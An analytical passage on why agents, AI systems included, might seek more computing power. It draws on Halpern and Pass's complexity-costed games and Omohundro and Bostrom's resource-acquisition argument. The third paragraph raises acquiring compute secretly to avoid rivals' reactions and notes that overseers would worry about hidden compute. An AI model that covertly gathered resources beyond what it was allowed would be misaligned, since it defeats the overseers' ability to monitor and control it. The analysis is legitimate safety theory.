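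Halpern and Pass define the value of a speedup as the improvement in the best available expected utility when the complexity of every program falls by up to a given factor. If the agent never prefers higher complexity, each program does at least as well as before, so the speedup can't lower the best available expected utility. This proof fails if a faster machine increases some of the harms counted as complexity, as with row hammer, where faster access to memory flipped more bits. The proof also doesn't cover other players, whose choices may change when they learn about the upgrade.

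### The reason to acquire more compute

Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom have argued that agents with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources, including computing power, because resources are useful for most purposes. Even if extra computation can do net harm, an agent is less likely to stop wanting computing power if it can have the capacity without using it. With the assumed curves in the table, an agent that has 100 units of compute would gain about 3 by expanding to 433. If it could leave further units idle, their value to it would be zero rather than negative. It could also use them for work it knows to be safe.

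The reason to acquire compute fails if having it is harmful, either because others react badly or because the agent can't trust itself with it. But the agent might be able to remove these obstacles without giving up the compute. If rivals would react badly, it could acquire the compute secretly, or first commit not to use it against them, though this risks starting a commitment race. If it doubts its own judgement, it could use part of the new compute for checks and isolation, provided the resources needed for defence don't grow too fast. People who want to oversee an AI might worry more if it hides its computing power than if it openly asks for more.

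Competition can also strengthen the incentive to compute more. Halpern and Pass allow a player's utility to depend on every player's complexity, so a player may care only about having a faster program than a rival. Two such players would each have a reason to buy more computers even if both would be better off with fewer. An agent that ignores harm to others has no reason to limit its computation for their sake, so those who would be harmed, or a designer acting for them, would have to impose the limit.

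The claim about almost any agent is therefore best read as a default. It is most plausible for an agent that nobody is watching closely, and that reliably recognizes dangerous computations and does what it judges best. An agent that negotiates with others who can inspect its hardware, or that often runs searches it doesn't understand, could reasonably turn down a free computer.
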